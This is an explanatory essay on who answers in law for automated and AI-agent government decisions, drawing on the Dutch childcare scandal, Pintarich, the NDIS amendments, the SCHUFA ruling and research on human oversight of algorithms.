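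By then the Council had created what its review calls a legal trap. Dutch courts normally may not use general principles, such as proportionality, to override an act of parliament that leaves no discretion. Because the judges had read the law as leaving none, they believed they could not soften the result. They debated the rule intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some participants later said the debates put heavy weight on consistency and that it was hard to voice discontent with the outcomes in particular cases.

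The Council did make smaller corrections. In 2016 it limited recovery to the previous five years and stopped the office from reclaiming an allowance over rounding differences. In March 2017 it ruled for parents in a CAF 11 case because the office had stopped their advances without due care. From 2015 it also helped to settle about 100 cases, roughly 10% of the cases about allowances reduced to zero. But nobody kept a register of the settlements, and the district courts did not know about them. The Raad van State review accepts that the settlements probably kept the Council from changing the rule. The Robodebt tribunal rulings similarly helped individual claimants but left the scheme in place.

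### What judges and parents could not see

The Council decided whether a parent owed money, while civil courts dealt with how the office collected it, so administrative judges saw little of the forced collection. When they asked about the consequences for families, the office's representatives routinely replied that parents could have a payment plan suited to their means. The representatives did not explain that the calculation for these plans left out some of the parents' other debts, so a family could get a plan it could not afford.

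The files were also unreliable. In *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, found that transparency and completeness did not guide officials when they compiled files for court cases. In several instances, the outcome they wanted influenced what information they provided. The Venice Commission wrote that the office seemed to have withheld general instructions from court files. The Council's review acknowledges that other investigators found that documents had been withheld, but says that this did not emerge in its own proceedings. Parents and their lawyers told the reviewers that documents they had sent in were missing from the files. These accounts can all be true, because a judge can't easily notice that a document is missing if nobody mentions it.

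No parent complained to the Council about the blacklist or the use of nationality in risk profiles. Dutch administrative judges examine a decision on the grounds the claimant raises, and parents could hardly object to tools they didn't know about. In a 2017 case about the environmental software AERIUS, the Council had ruled that agencies must disclose the choices and data behind such systems, but that ruling was of little use to someone who didn't know a model was involved. A person harmed by a chain of AI agents would be in the same position unless the agency disclosed which agents had handled the case.

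Procedure made this worse. The office issued separate decisions for each year and each stage, and parents had to challenge every one they disagreed with. Many had no lawyer, and state-funded legal aid did not cover the first objection. The courts dismissed many appeals without considering their substance because parents had missed a formal requirement, such as a deadline or a fee.

### The Council changes its reading

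On 23 October 2019, the Council abandoned the strict rule in two judgments. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, but the Council now interpreted them as allowing for proportionality. One of the cases concerned parents who had received 15,937 euros in each of two years and could not account for 2,174 euros in the first and 8,016 euros in the second. After the judgments, the office had to weigh the size of the shortfall, and parents who had lost under the old rule could ask it to reconsider.

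According to the Council's review, most legal scholars who have since written about the earlier reading consider it wrong, though the strict reading of Article 26 has more supporters than the strict reading of the childcare law. But academics published no criticism of the rule before October 2019, according to the same review.

The Council was slower to accept blame. In January 2021 the president of its judicial division, Van Ettekoven (2021), called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge the highest administrative court on a point of law. By November the Council had concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and it apologised for failing to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect. It maintained that a proportional rule would not have helped parents who could prove nothing, and that those with large gaps would still have owed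 a lot. In the case above, the parents would have had to repay about half for the second year.

This review is candid, but the Council conducted it itself. Outside moderators led the interviews with judges, parents and lawyers, yet an independent committee that supervised the process said it could not tell how far the moderators had pressed for answers. The committee also said the internal interviews gave it no clear view of how the Council's culture had contributed to the delay.

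### Who answered

The parliamentary report of December 2020 blamed all three branches of government. Ministers and parliament had made a rigid law, the finance ministry had run the allowance as a mass process, and the courts had helped sustain a harsh practice that the law did not require. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, the committee's chair, Van Dam (2020), said there had always been someone else who had to take the first or the decisive step.

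There had been chances to act. The Council of State's advisory division, which comments on bills, had warned against passing the benefits law without a hardship clause. The body that represents the judiciary had pointed out that such a clause could lead to frequent appeals. In 2017 the tax administration's chief legal adviser described serious problems in an internal memo, but Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020.

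The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte later told parliament that resigning had been right, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021). But an election was already due two months later, and Rutte also led the next cabinet. The inquiry that prompted the resignation had not covered the risk profiles, the blacklist or the conduct of lower-ranking officials.

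A second inquiry examined why the scandal had been possible and looked at anti-fraud policy more widely. Its February 2024 report, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, concluded that the benefits office had acted unlawfully and that all branches of the state had failed to provide legal protection.

Criminal law played almost no part. The finance ministry reported its own benefits office to prosecutors in 2020 over possible discrimination and extortion by officials, but in January 2021 the prosecution service decided not to open a criminal investigation. Under Dutch case law, the state itself is immune from prosecution.

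The data protection authority (AP) fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for violations that included keeping the dual nationality records and using nationality in the risk model. In 2022 it imposed another fine of 3.7 million euros over the blacklist and accused the tax administration, its senior officials and the minister of years of carelessness and negligence. Both fines came out of public money. In August 2025 AP asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

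### Compensation in 2026

Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply for compensation. The government received more than 69,000 applications and had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Each parent it recognises as a victim receives at least 30,000 euros. Official answers to the senate, published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), show that about 60% of recognised victims received exactly that amount and 40% received more. The average was about 40,400 euros. By the end of 2025, the government had paid more than 1.7 billion euros in total, which at that average implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

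The minimum payment spares most parents from having to prove how much they lost. For the family in the hypothetical case, it would be nearly three times one year's demand, though it might not make up for a lost home or years of debt. The amount does not depend on how a parent came under suspicion. Amnesty objected in 2021 that the scheme offered no effective redress for discrimination by the model.

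Parents with greater losses could claim additional damages until 31 March 2026. Another 286 applied in the following two months, and the government is weighing the interests involved before rejecting any application as late. Parents' access to their own files has also remained a problem. In its *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* of 17 March 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën was still updating parliament on its work to provide them.

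## Whose decision is it in law?

In Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal, everybody knew which public body had made the decisions, and the dispute was about whether those decisions were lawful. If an AI agent writes to tell Maria Silva that her grant has ended, a court may have to decide whether anyone with the power to end the grant has done so before considering whether that was lawful.

### Powers belong to offices

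A public body can end a grant only if a statute gives someone the power to do so. The statute usually gives that power to the holder of an office, such as a minister, the secretary of a department or the chief executive of an agency. Suppose the law on Maria's grant reads, "The Secretary may end a grant if satisfied that the recipient has a job." The Secretary's department handles thousands of grants a week, so the Secretary will never see Maria's file.

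One solution is for the Secretary to delegate the power by signing an instrument that allows officials above a certain grade to end grants. Those officials then decide each case for themselves, and officials without the delegation have no power to end a grant. The Secretary generally needs statutory permission to delegate, and some statutes reserve particular powers for the Secretary.

Officials in British ministries often need no formal delegation, because of a principle named after the 1943 English case *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*. The government had requisitioned a food manufacturer's factory during the war, in a letter signed by an official. The company objected that the people who legally held the power had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected this. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so parliament must expect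 officials to perform them. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers for it to parliament.

The principle has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the convictions of the Irish politician Gerry Adams for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. The law required the Secretary of State to consider Adams's detention personally, but a junior minister had done it.

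Delegation and *Carltona* both assume that the power passes to a person. Lord Greene's argument relied on responsible officials, whom a minister can choose, instruct and discipline. A minister can switch an AI agent off but can't discipline it. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), Bucharest legal scholar Anca-Monica Ardeleanu argues that an algorithm cannot hold administrative authority because it lacks legal standing. She also thinks the traditional view that officials remain the final decision-makers is increasingly hard to maintain.

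Software can still do much of the work. If an official uses a calculator to apply a payment formula, nobody thinks the calculator made the decision. The same reasoning can cover a large rule-based system, because someone with authority chose in advance what it would do in each kind of case. The reasoning is less convincing for an agent that reads a file and reaches a conclusion nobody chose beforehand. Unless an official adopts that conclusion or a statute makes it count as an official's decision, there may be no legal decision.

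### The letter that was not a decision

An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich lost a court case for this reason. He owed about 1.16 million dollars for 2010 to 2013, including roughly 335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the tax office to waive all the interest and agree to a payment arrangement.

In December 2014 Pintarich received a letter that an official had produced by entering details into a computer template. The letter stated that the tax office would accept a lump sum if he paid by 30 January 2015. He paid, but the tax office later maintained that it had never decided to waive the interest.

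In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the three Federal Court of Australia judges who heard Pintarich's appeal agreed with him about what the letter meant. On a natural reading, it offered to accept the lump sum in full discharge of both the tax and the interest, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. But the majority held that a decision normally requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. The tax office had sent the letter, but no official had considered whether to waive the interest, so there was no decision to waive it.

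Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that the two elements fairly describe what usually happens, but he doubted that a court should insist on them where "intelligent" systems make decisions. He observed that complex decisions made without human mental processes had once been inconceivable but were becoming ordinary. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could issue something that looked like a decision and then disown it because of what its officials had or hadn't been thinking.

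In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The majority's view therefore stands, though scholars have criticised it. *Deliberation and automation*, a peer-reviewed article on the case, argues for interpreting "decision" more flexibly in Australia's main judicial review statute.

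### What an agent's letter would be worth

Suppose Maria's letter agent writes to tell her that her grant has ended, no official looks at the case, and no statute mentions computers. The majority's approach implies that nobody has ended the grant. In principle this helps her, because the agency still owes her the money. But she may find it harder to challenge the letter under a statute that allows courts to review only "decisions", although Australians have other routes to court that don't depend on that word. On Kerr's approach, the letter could be a decision, which she could ask a court to set aside.

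Now suppose Maria owes $5,000 from an earlier overpayment, and the agent misreads a policy and sends her a letter saying the agency has waived the debt. The majority's approach would allow the agency to disown the letter, even if Maria had spent her savings because of it. Under Kerr's approach, the waiver might bind the agency unless it had a lawful way to withdraw it.

Kerr's approach seems fairer to an honest person who relied on a clear letter. Maria has no way to find out what anybody was thinking, whereas the agency chose the software and could have made someone read the letters. There is a good argument on the other side, which is that Parliament gave the power to forgive debts to an office-holder, so a software fault shouldn't count as a use of that power. Otherwise, people might try to trick agents into writing generous letters. But a decision obtained by fraud can usually be reversed,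 so Kerr's approach need not reward trickery.

The majority's test is less decisive in the version of Maria's case with an official, because twelve seconds is probably enough time for a mental process of some kind. Even if there was a decision, a court would still have to ask whether so brief a look was lawful.

### Statutes that answer the question in advance

Legislatures can avoid the problem with a deeming provision, a clause that requires courts to treat one thing as another. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act lets the Secretary arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the Secretary's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 also allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. If such a clause covered Maria's grant, the agent's letter could count as the Secretary's decision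 even if nobody had thought about it.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 Australian statutes that authorise automated decisions. Parliament added these provisions one at a time, starting more than twenty years ago, and they are inconsistent: some only give authority, while others include safeguards. Most of the systems in use apply relatively simple rules. The older provisions refer only to "computer programs", which presumably includes AI agents, although the drafters can't have had agents in mind.

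A deeming provision settles who made a decision but does not make the decision lawful. Section 6A, which could attribute a program's output to the Secretary, was already in force when Robodebt began, but it did not make income averaging lawful.

Discretionary decisions are more difficult. When a statute provides that an official "may" do something, the official has to consider whether to do it in each case. Officials can follow a policy, but courts generally expect them to remain willing to listen to someone with an unusual case. A program that always gives the same answer in the same circumstances doesn't allow for this. Treating its output as the Secretary's decision doesn't obviously solve the problem, unless the statute also permits the Secretary to exercise discretion that way.

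### The NDIS amendments of 2026

Australia has passed a law that tries to do this. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. Parliament passed amendments to its governing Act on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The amendments received assent the next day (abilityNEWS, 2026).

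The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains the automation clauses. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme may arrange in writing for a computer program to take "administrative action", which includes making all or part of a decision. The law then treats that action, for all purposes, as the chief executive's own. The chief executive can't delegate the power to make these arrangements.

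The clauses explicitly cover what the memorandum calls evaluative determinations. These include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim is in order. Before a program can make such a determination, the chief executive must publish a "standard operating procedure instrument" that lists circumstances in which the answer must always be the same. These circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect.

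For example, a program might always approve equipment that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. Claims that don't match any of the listed circumstances go to a human. In effect, the chief executive exercises the discretion once, in advance, for every case of the same kind. The department therefore says truly discretionary cases will stay with people.

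This design suits a rule-based program better than an AI agent. Under it, an agent couldn't decide whether a wheelchair was a reasonable expense, because nobody would have fixed the answer beforehand. But an agency might use an agent to read an invoice and report whether the item is on the approved list. The fixed rule would then apply to whatever the agent reported. If the agent misread the invoice, the rule would produce the wrong answer, which is how Maria's eligibility agent went wrong.

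The Act initially lists four sections for automation, mostly concerning claims and payments. The agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day, and many already go through computers. The minister can add other parts of the Act by an instrument that parliament can reject. The department is already considering whether computers could decide if applicants meet the age and residency requirements.

The power is subject to several safeguards. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do. If the law already requires the agency to notify a person of an action, the notice must disclose that a program took it. The chief executive can also replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", can backdate the replacement as far as the day of the original action, and must report on such corrections every year. People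 keep their existing rights to merits review and judicial review.

In July the House of Representatives added a requirement to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days ahead and an independent review in 2029, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The Senate's August amendments, listed in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), did not change the automation clauses. They did require the agency to explain why a debt exists and give participants 28 days to respond before it decides whether to recover the money.

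An automated action remains valid even if the chief executive fails to take reasonable steps or the notice doesn't mention the program, so these safeguards are weaker than they look. The department's reason is that doubt about thousands of daily decisions could disrupt people's support. This is a serious concern when most of the decisions are payments, but keeping the actions valid means that a person can't overturn a refusal just because the agency broke the rules on automation. They would have to show that the refusal itself was wrong or unlawful.

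In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) criticised the original bill on behalf of a research institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They knew of no earlier Australian law that explicitly allowed discretionary decisions to be automated, and they argued that people should generally make such decisions unless automation clearly benefits the person affected. They also objected that only the chief executive could replace a faulty result, and had no duty to consider requests to do so.

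The volume of claims supports this second objection. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 corrections to consider every day. Staff could prepare the files, and one correction could cover many similar claims, but the official who first notices a mistake still can't use this power to fix it. Brennan and colleagues also feared that the Act would prevent internal review, because officials can't review decisions they were involved in and the program's decisions count as the chief executive's. The revised memorandum describes a clause that lets the chief executive personally review the program's decisions, which seems to answer at least part of this concern.

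Another gap may matter more for AI agents. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an agency doesn't generally need statutory authority for a program that only assists a human, such as by recommending an outcome. A chain of agents could do everything except sign the decision, and the agency might then argue that the new safeguards don't apply. That argument might fail because the amendments define administrative action to include steps "related to" making a decision.

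### A proposal for the whole government

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill's main elements as transparency about where agencies use automation, mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review.

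One of Chaney's examples is a tool that sets the level of support for older people who receive care at home. For most of a year, staff could not override a result even if they believed it was wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government then allowed them to depart from results that were "clearly incorrect". Before then, a human took part in each assessment but had no power over the outcome, so it is hard to see in what sense that person made the decision.

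The bill went through its first two formal stages on the day Chaney introduced it, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no votes on it. Bills from independent members rarely become law in Australia without government support. The government accepted the Robodebt commission's recommendation to consider a consistent framework for automated decisions and consulted on one in 2024, but hadn't legislated for one when Chaney introduced her bill.

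### When an earlier step is the decision

Maria might reasonably say that the decision was made before the final step, when the matching agent linked her to the wrong payroll record, because the outcome was nearly certain from then on.

Under Australian administrative law, the false match itself is probably not a decision. The Attorney-General's Department explains that a decision is normally something final or operative that settles the matter. Automated steps that merely contribute to it are not decisions. Maria can still challenge the final decision on the ground that it relied on a false match. But excluding the earlier steps becomes a problem if the final decision-maker or the reviewer has to accept their results.

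Brennan and colleagues worried about this in the NDIS. Government consultation documents described an assessment of a person's support needs as an "input" to the decision on a funding plan, not as a reviewable decision. A tribunal that thought the assessment was wrong could order another one but could not change the plan.

EU data protection law takes a broader view, following a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks a score that estimated how likely a person was to repay a loan. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA for the information behind the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how it calculated scores but would not disclose how it weighted the information. It argued that the banks made the decisions and that it only helped them.

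Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case.

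The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and so didn't have to give an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to give one but wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closed the gap by making the scoring agency answerable for the score, without relieving the bank of responsibility for refusing the loan.

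There is a good case for applying the test to Maria's matching agent. The agent processed her personal data automatically and produced a probability, and the match was not questioned later in the chain. Ending a disability grant has a legal effect.

The cases also differ in that SCHUFA's score predicted how a person would behave, while the matching agent estimated whether two records belonged to the same person. The ruling concerned contracts, and a public grant usually isn't a contract. These differences seem minor, because Article 22 covers automated processing in general and its wording isn't limited to contracts. The more important difference is that SCHUFA and the banks were separate organisations. If Maria's agency runs all three agents, it holds the information needed to explain the match and can't blame anyone else for it. The ruling would matter most if the agency that keeps the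 payroll register, or a private supplier, ran the matching agent and sent the grant agency only "employed: yes".

It may also be hard to show that someone "draws strongly" on a result, because the Court gave no percentage. Suppose an agent links 1,000 people to payroll records with the same confidence as in Maria's case, and about 280 of the links are wrong. An official who ends all 1,000 grants is plainly relying on the agent. A careful official who discovers 250 of the wrong links ends only 750 grants.

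But if the agent's confidence were 0.98, only about 20 links would be wrong. An official who caught every mistake would still follow the agent in 98% of cases, which looks much like blind reliance. If anyone had recorded the cases the agent got wrong, a court would learn more from those.

The ruling does not limit a chain to a single decision. The match and the eligibility finding might both count as decisions under Article 22, while administrative law still focuses on one final decision by one office-holder. The bodies involved may then have different obligations to Maria. The Dutch data protection authority asked the tax administration to test its selection tools against Article 22, which suggests that regulators are prepared to look at early steps in public decisions.

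British courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came after the UK had left the EU, and the UK has since replaced its own version of Article 22. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since 5 February 2026, people subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing have had the right to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These rights don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. For Maria, much would depend on whether 12 seconds counts as meaningful involvement.

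### Child benefit and the missing return flights

When one public body supplies the data and another makes the decision, each can blame the other. The UK had a case like this in 2025. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit, which generally stops if the claimant is abroad for more than eight weeks. HMRC used Home Office travel records to look for families who had left the country and not come back, and it stopped payments to about 23,500 claimants.

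The records did not include every return journey. Some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast but returned through Dublin, crossing the land border without passport checks. The figure of 23,500 counts all stopped payments, whether or not stopping them was a mistake, but many of the families affected still lived in the UK.

HMRC had piloted the scheme with a second check against payroll records, which could show that a parent was still working in the UK. It dropped that check when it expanded the scheme. After the errors became public, it apologised, restored the check and reviewed the cases.

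Both bodies contributed to the errors, but only HMRC had the power to stop child benefit, so in administrative law the decisions were HMRC's. HMRC also chose to treat a missing record as evidence of absence. As in Robodebt, this was an unjustified inference from another body's data. The Home Office still had duties under data protection law, including taking reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. If the UK followed the SCHUFA ruling, a parent might also argue that the Home Office had made an automated decision, because HMRC drew strongly on its records.

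### Jobseekers and the discretion nobody used

In Australia, a system that penalises people on unemployment payments continued to apply an old law after parliament had changed it. The penalties are for repeatedly failing to complete required tasks, such as job interviews and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and Services Australia manage the system together, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*.

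The law once required a person's payment to be cancelled after enough failures. In 2022, Parliament gave the decision-maker discretion over whether to cancel, so that they could consider the person's circumstances first. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation found that the system was not changed to match the new law (*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025).

The software went on as before and cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 people, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Information Age gives both 964 and 1,009. The Ombudsman found that both agencies had acted contrary to the law and that the effect on vulnerable people may have been catastrophic. DEWR had also failed to develop a safeguard that the legislation required for automated decisions.

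This case shows the limits of a deeming provision. A statute could treat every cancellation as the Secretary's decision, but the Secretary now had to consider whether to cancel, and neither a person nor the program had done so. The program still did what its designers had intended under the old law, so a test against the original specification would have found nothing wrong.

An AI agent might do better here if someone gave it the new law and told it to look for reasons not to cancel. It might also keep following an old instruction that an official had forgotten to update, or apply the discretion differently to similar people. Either way, someone would have to be in charge of checking the agent's instructions whenever the law changed. When one agency is responsible for the policy and another for the payments, they need to agree on who that is.

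In the *Secretary's statement in response to the Ombudsman's report*, the head of DEWR said the department would work with Services Australia to implement the recommendations. DEWR had already paused some decisions over concerns that the system was not operating in line with the law. It had also commissioned two reviews, one of whether the decisions followed the legislation and one of whether the software followed the department's own rules.

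## Does approval by a human official settle who is answerable?

When an AI system contributes to a bad decision, people often say that the person who approved the decision is responsible. On this view, Maria Silva's complaint is with the official who spent 12 seconds on her case, because that official could have refused to end her grant. The view gives her someone to blame and lets an agency adopt AI without rethinking who decides.

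The agency has to defend the decision in court whoever approved it. Huq notes that legal responsibility stays with the public authority when AI assists an official. Approval by an official therefore doesn't make the agency less answerable, and it rarely makes the official personally answerable to Maria. But it can change which legal protections she has.

### How much human involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). Otherwise, an agency could avoid the article by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. The authorities also read the article as a prohibition, so it protects people who have never objected. It has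 exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions that EU or national law authorises. A benefits agency would probably rely on the last exception.

Reviewers also need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, as the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, put it in 2019. They have to weigh and interpret the recommendation, and should not routinely apply it.

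In August 2026 the Dutch authority AP, which had earlier fined the finance minister over the childcare scandal, fined Uber 824,990,000 euros under Articles 22 and 13, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software had suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings. AP held that a human should have reviewed these decisions first, and Uber said it would appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Maria's case is harder because a human did look at her file, though only briefly.

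Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. With parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on whether human involvement in a particular kind of case counts as meaningful, so a government could try to classify a quick check as meaningful.

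The same Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in decisions by the intelligence services than in those by other public bodies. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Maria's official had that opportunity, so the decision would clearly not count as entirely automated under this test.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a consultation draft, says the reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take into account the data behind the decision. The review must come before the decision takes effect and must happen in every case, so spot-checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the human was involved. Neither the Act nor the draft sets a minimum time for the review.

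The official in Maria's case had the authority to override the decision but saw only a letter, and so couldn't take the confidence score or the payroll record into account. Under the ICO's criteria, the decision was probably solely automated.

The regulator reached a similar conclusion about British employers who use software to score job applicants. Most employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* believed that their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a manager reads the applications that the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated even though the manager makes the final click. The same manager can thus make a human decision about one applicant and an automated one about another. An agency therefore can't defend Maria's decision by showing that the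 official studied other files carefully.

It is less clear how these criteria apply to chains of agents. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the UK data protection regulator invited evidence until 20 November 2026 on questions including logging and who counts as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. By then a new body, the Information Commission, had taken over the ICO's functions (*Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

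### The agency's dilemma

Suppose the British rules applied to Maria, and her agency insisted that the official had really made the decision. If a court agreed, she would lose the special rights that come with a solely automated decision. But the agency would then have to defend the official's reasoning.

The *Tameside* case of 1976 concerned a British minister's order to a local council about its schools. Lord Diplock, sitting in Britain's highest court, said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Drawing on this, Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include finding out whether the system is suitable and reliable. On that view, Maria could ask what the agency knew about the matching agent when its official accepted that she had a job.

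The duty is fairly weak, though, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq thinks it can work, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about that system's reliability becomes.

If the agency instead concedes that the official's part was a formality, Maria keeps the special rights. She can ask a human to reconsider the decision, and that reconsideration must be more than a formality, according to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*. The agency might also face a stricter rule if it used information about her disability. A solely automated decision based even partly on health data needs either her explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract.

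### Do officials notice when the software is wrong?

All these tests assume that a reviewer with enough authority and information will catch mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice too readily, and the experimental evidence on it is more mixed than critics of human oversight often suggest.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants, 904 participants and 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. None of the experiments found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

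The second experiment did find what the researchers call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from software or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had just happened, had made these participants more alert to discrimination. If so, it is unclear how long the effect would last.

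People could defer too much to both algorithms and experts, so these null results do not show that officials are good at finding errors. The participants also had contradictory evidence, which Maria's official did not have.

Dutch police officers were selective in another way, trusting and following recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 article, reports this result from a two-by-two experiment with a mock advisory system, in which explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. This tendency helps when the software is wrong and the officer's instinct is right, but it is a problem when an official already suspects that people on disability grants are secretly working.

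The most encouraging result comes from real work at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused a risk tool to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had information from the call and could look up the family's records, which gave them grounds to doubt the score.

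Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the rest, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. This was a small trial in medicine, but it suggests that plausible mistakes can still mislead competent reviewers who have some training.

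Giving reviewers extra duties can also make their checks less effective. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. An agency that makes officials justify each override in writing, but not each approval, might get fewer overrides for the same reason.

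There is less evidence about agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that new users of Anthropic's programming agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have replaced routine approval with closer attention to signs of trouble. Programmers can test code and undo changes, however, whereas Maria's official might never learn that a decision was wrong.

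British asylum officials already use AI to summarise interviews and search policy documents. A Home Office pilot published in 2025 found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that nobody has adequately assessed how the tools affect the quality of decisions. Officials can check every summary against the transcript, but that would use up much of the time the summaries save.

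### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies give governments and suppliers a reason to use flawed tools. If someone objects that a tool is unreliable, the agency can answer that a human makes the final decision.

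For example, an agency would find it hard to justify ending grants automatically on matches as weak as Maria's, but it might accept the same matches if an official approves each case. If the official sees only the letter, the approval step makes a bad cutoff look acceptable without catching the errors the cutoff lets through.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or its representatives, would then decide whether to approve that justification. This would have forced Maria's agency to test whether officials can spot false matches from a letter. A test with a few dozen known errors would probably have been enough to show that they can't.

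The Allegheny study counts against the more pessimistic reading of Green, since the reviewers did catch some errors. But it fits his proposal, because it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. His argument also needs a comparison with officials working without software, since an imperfect tool with imperfect oversight could still be better than a manual process.

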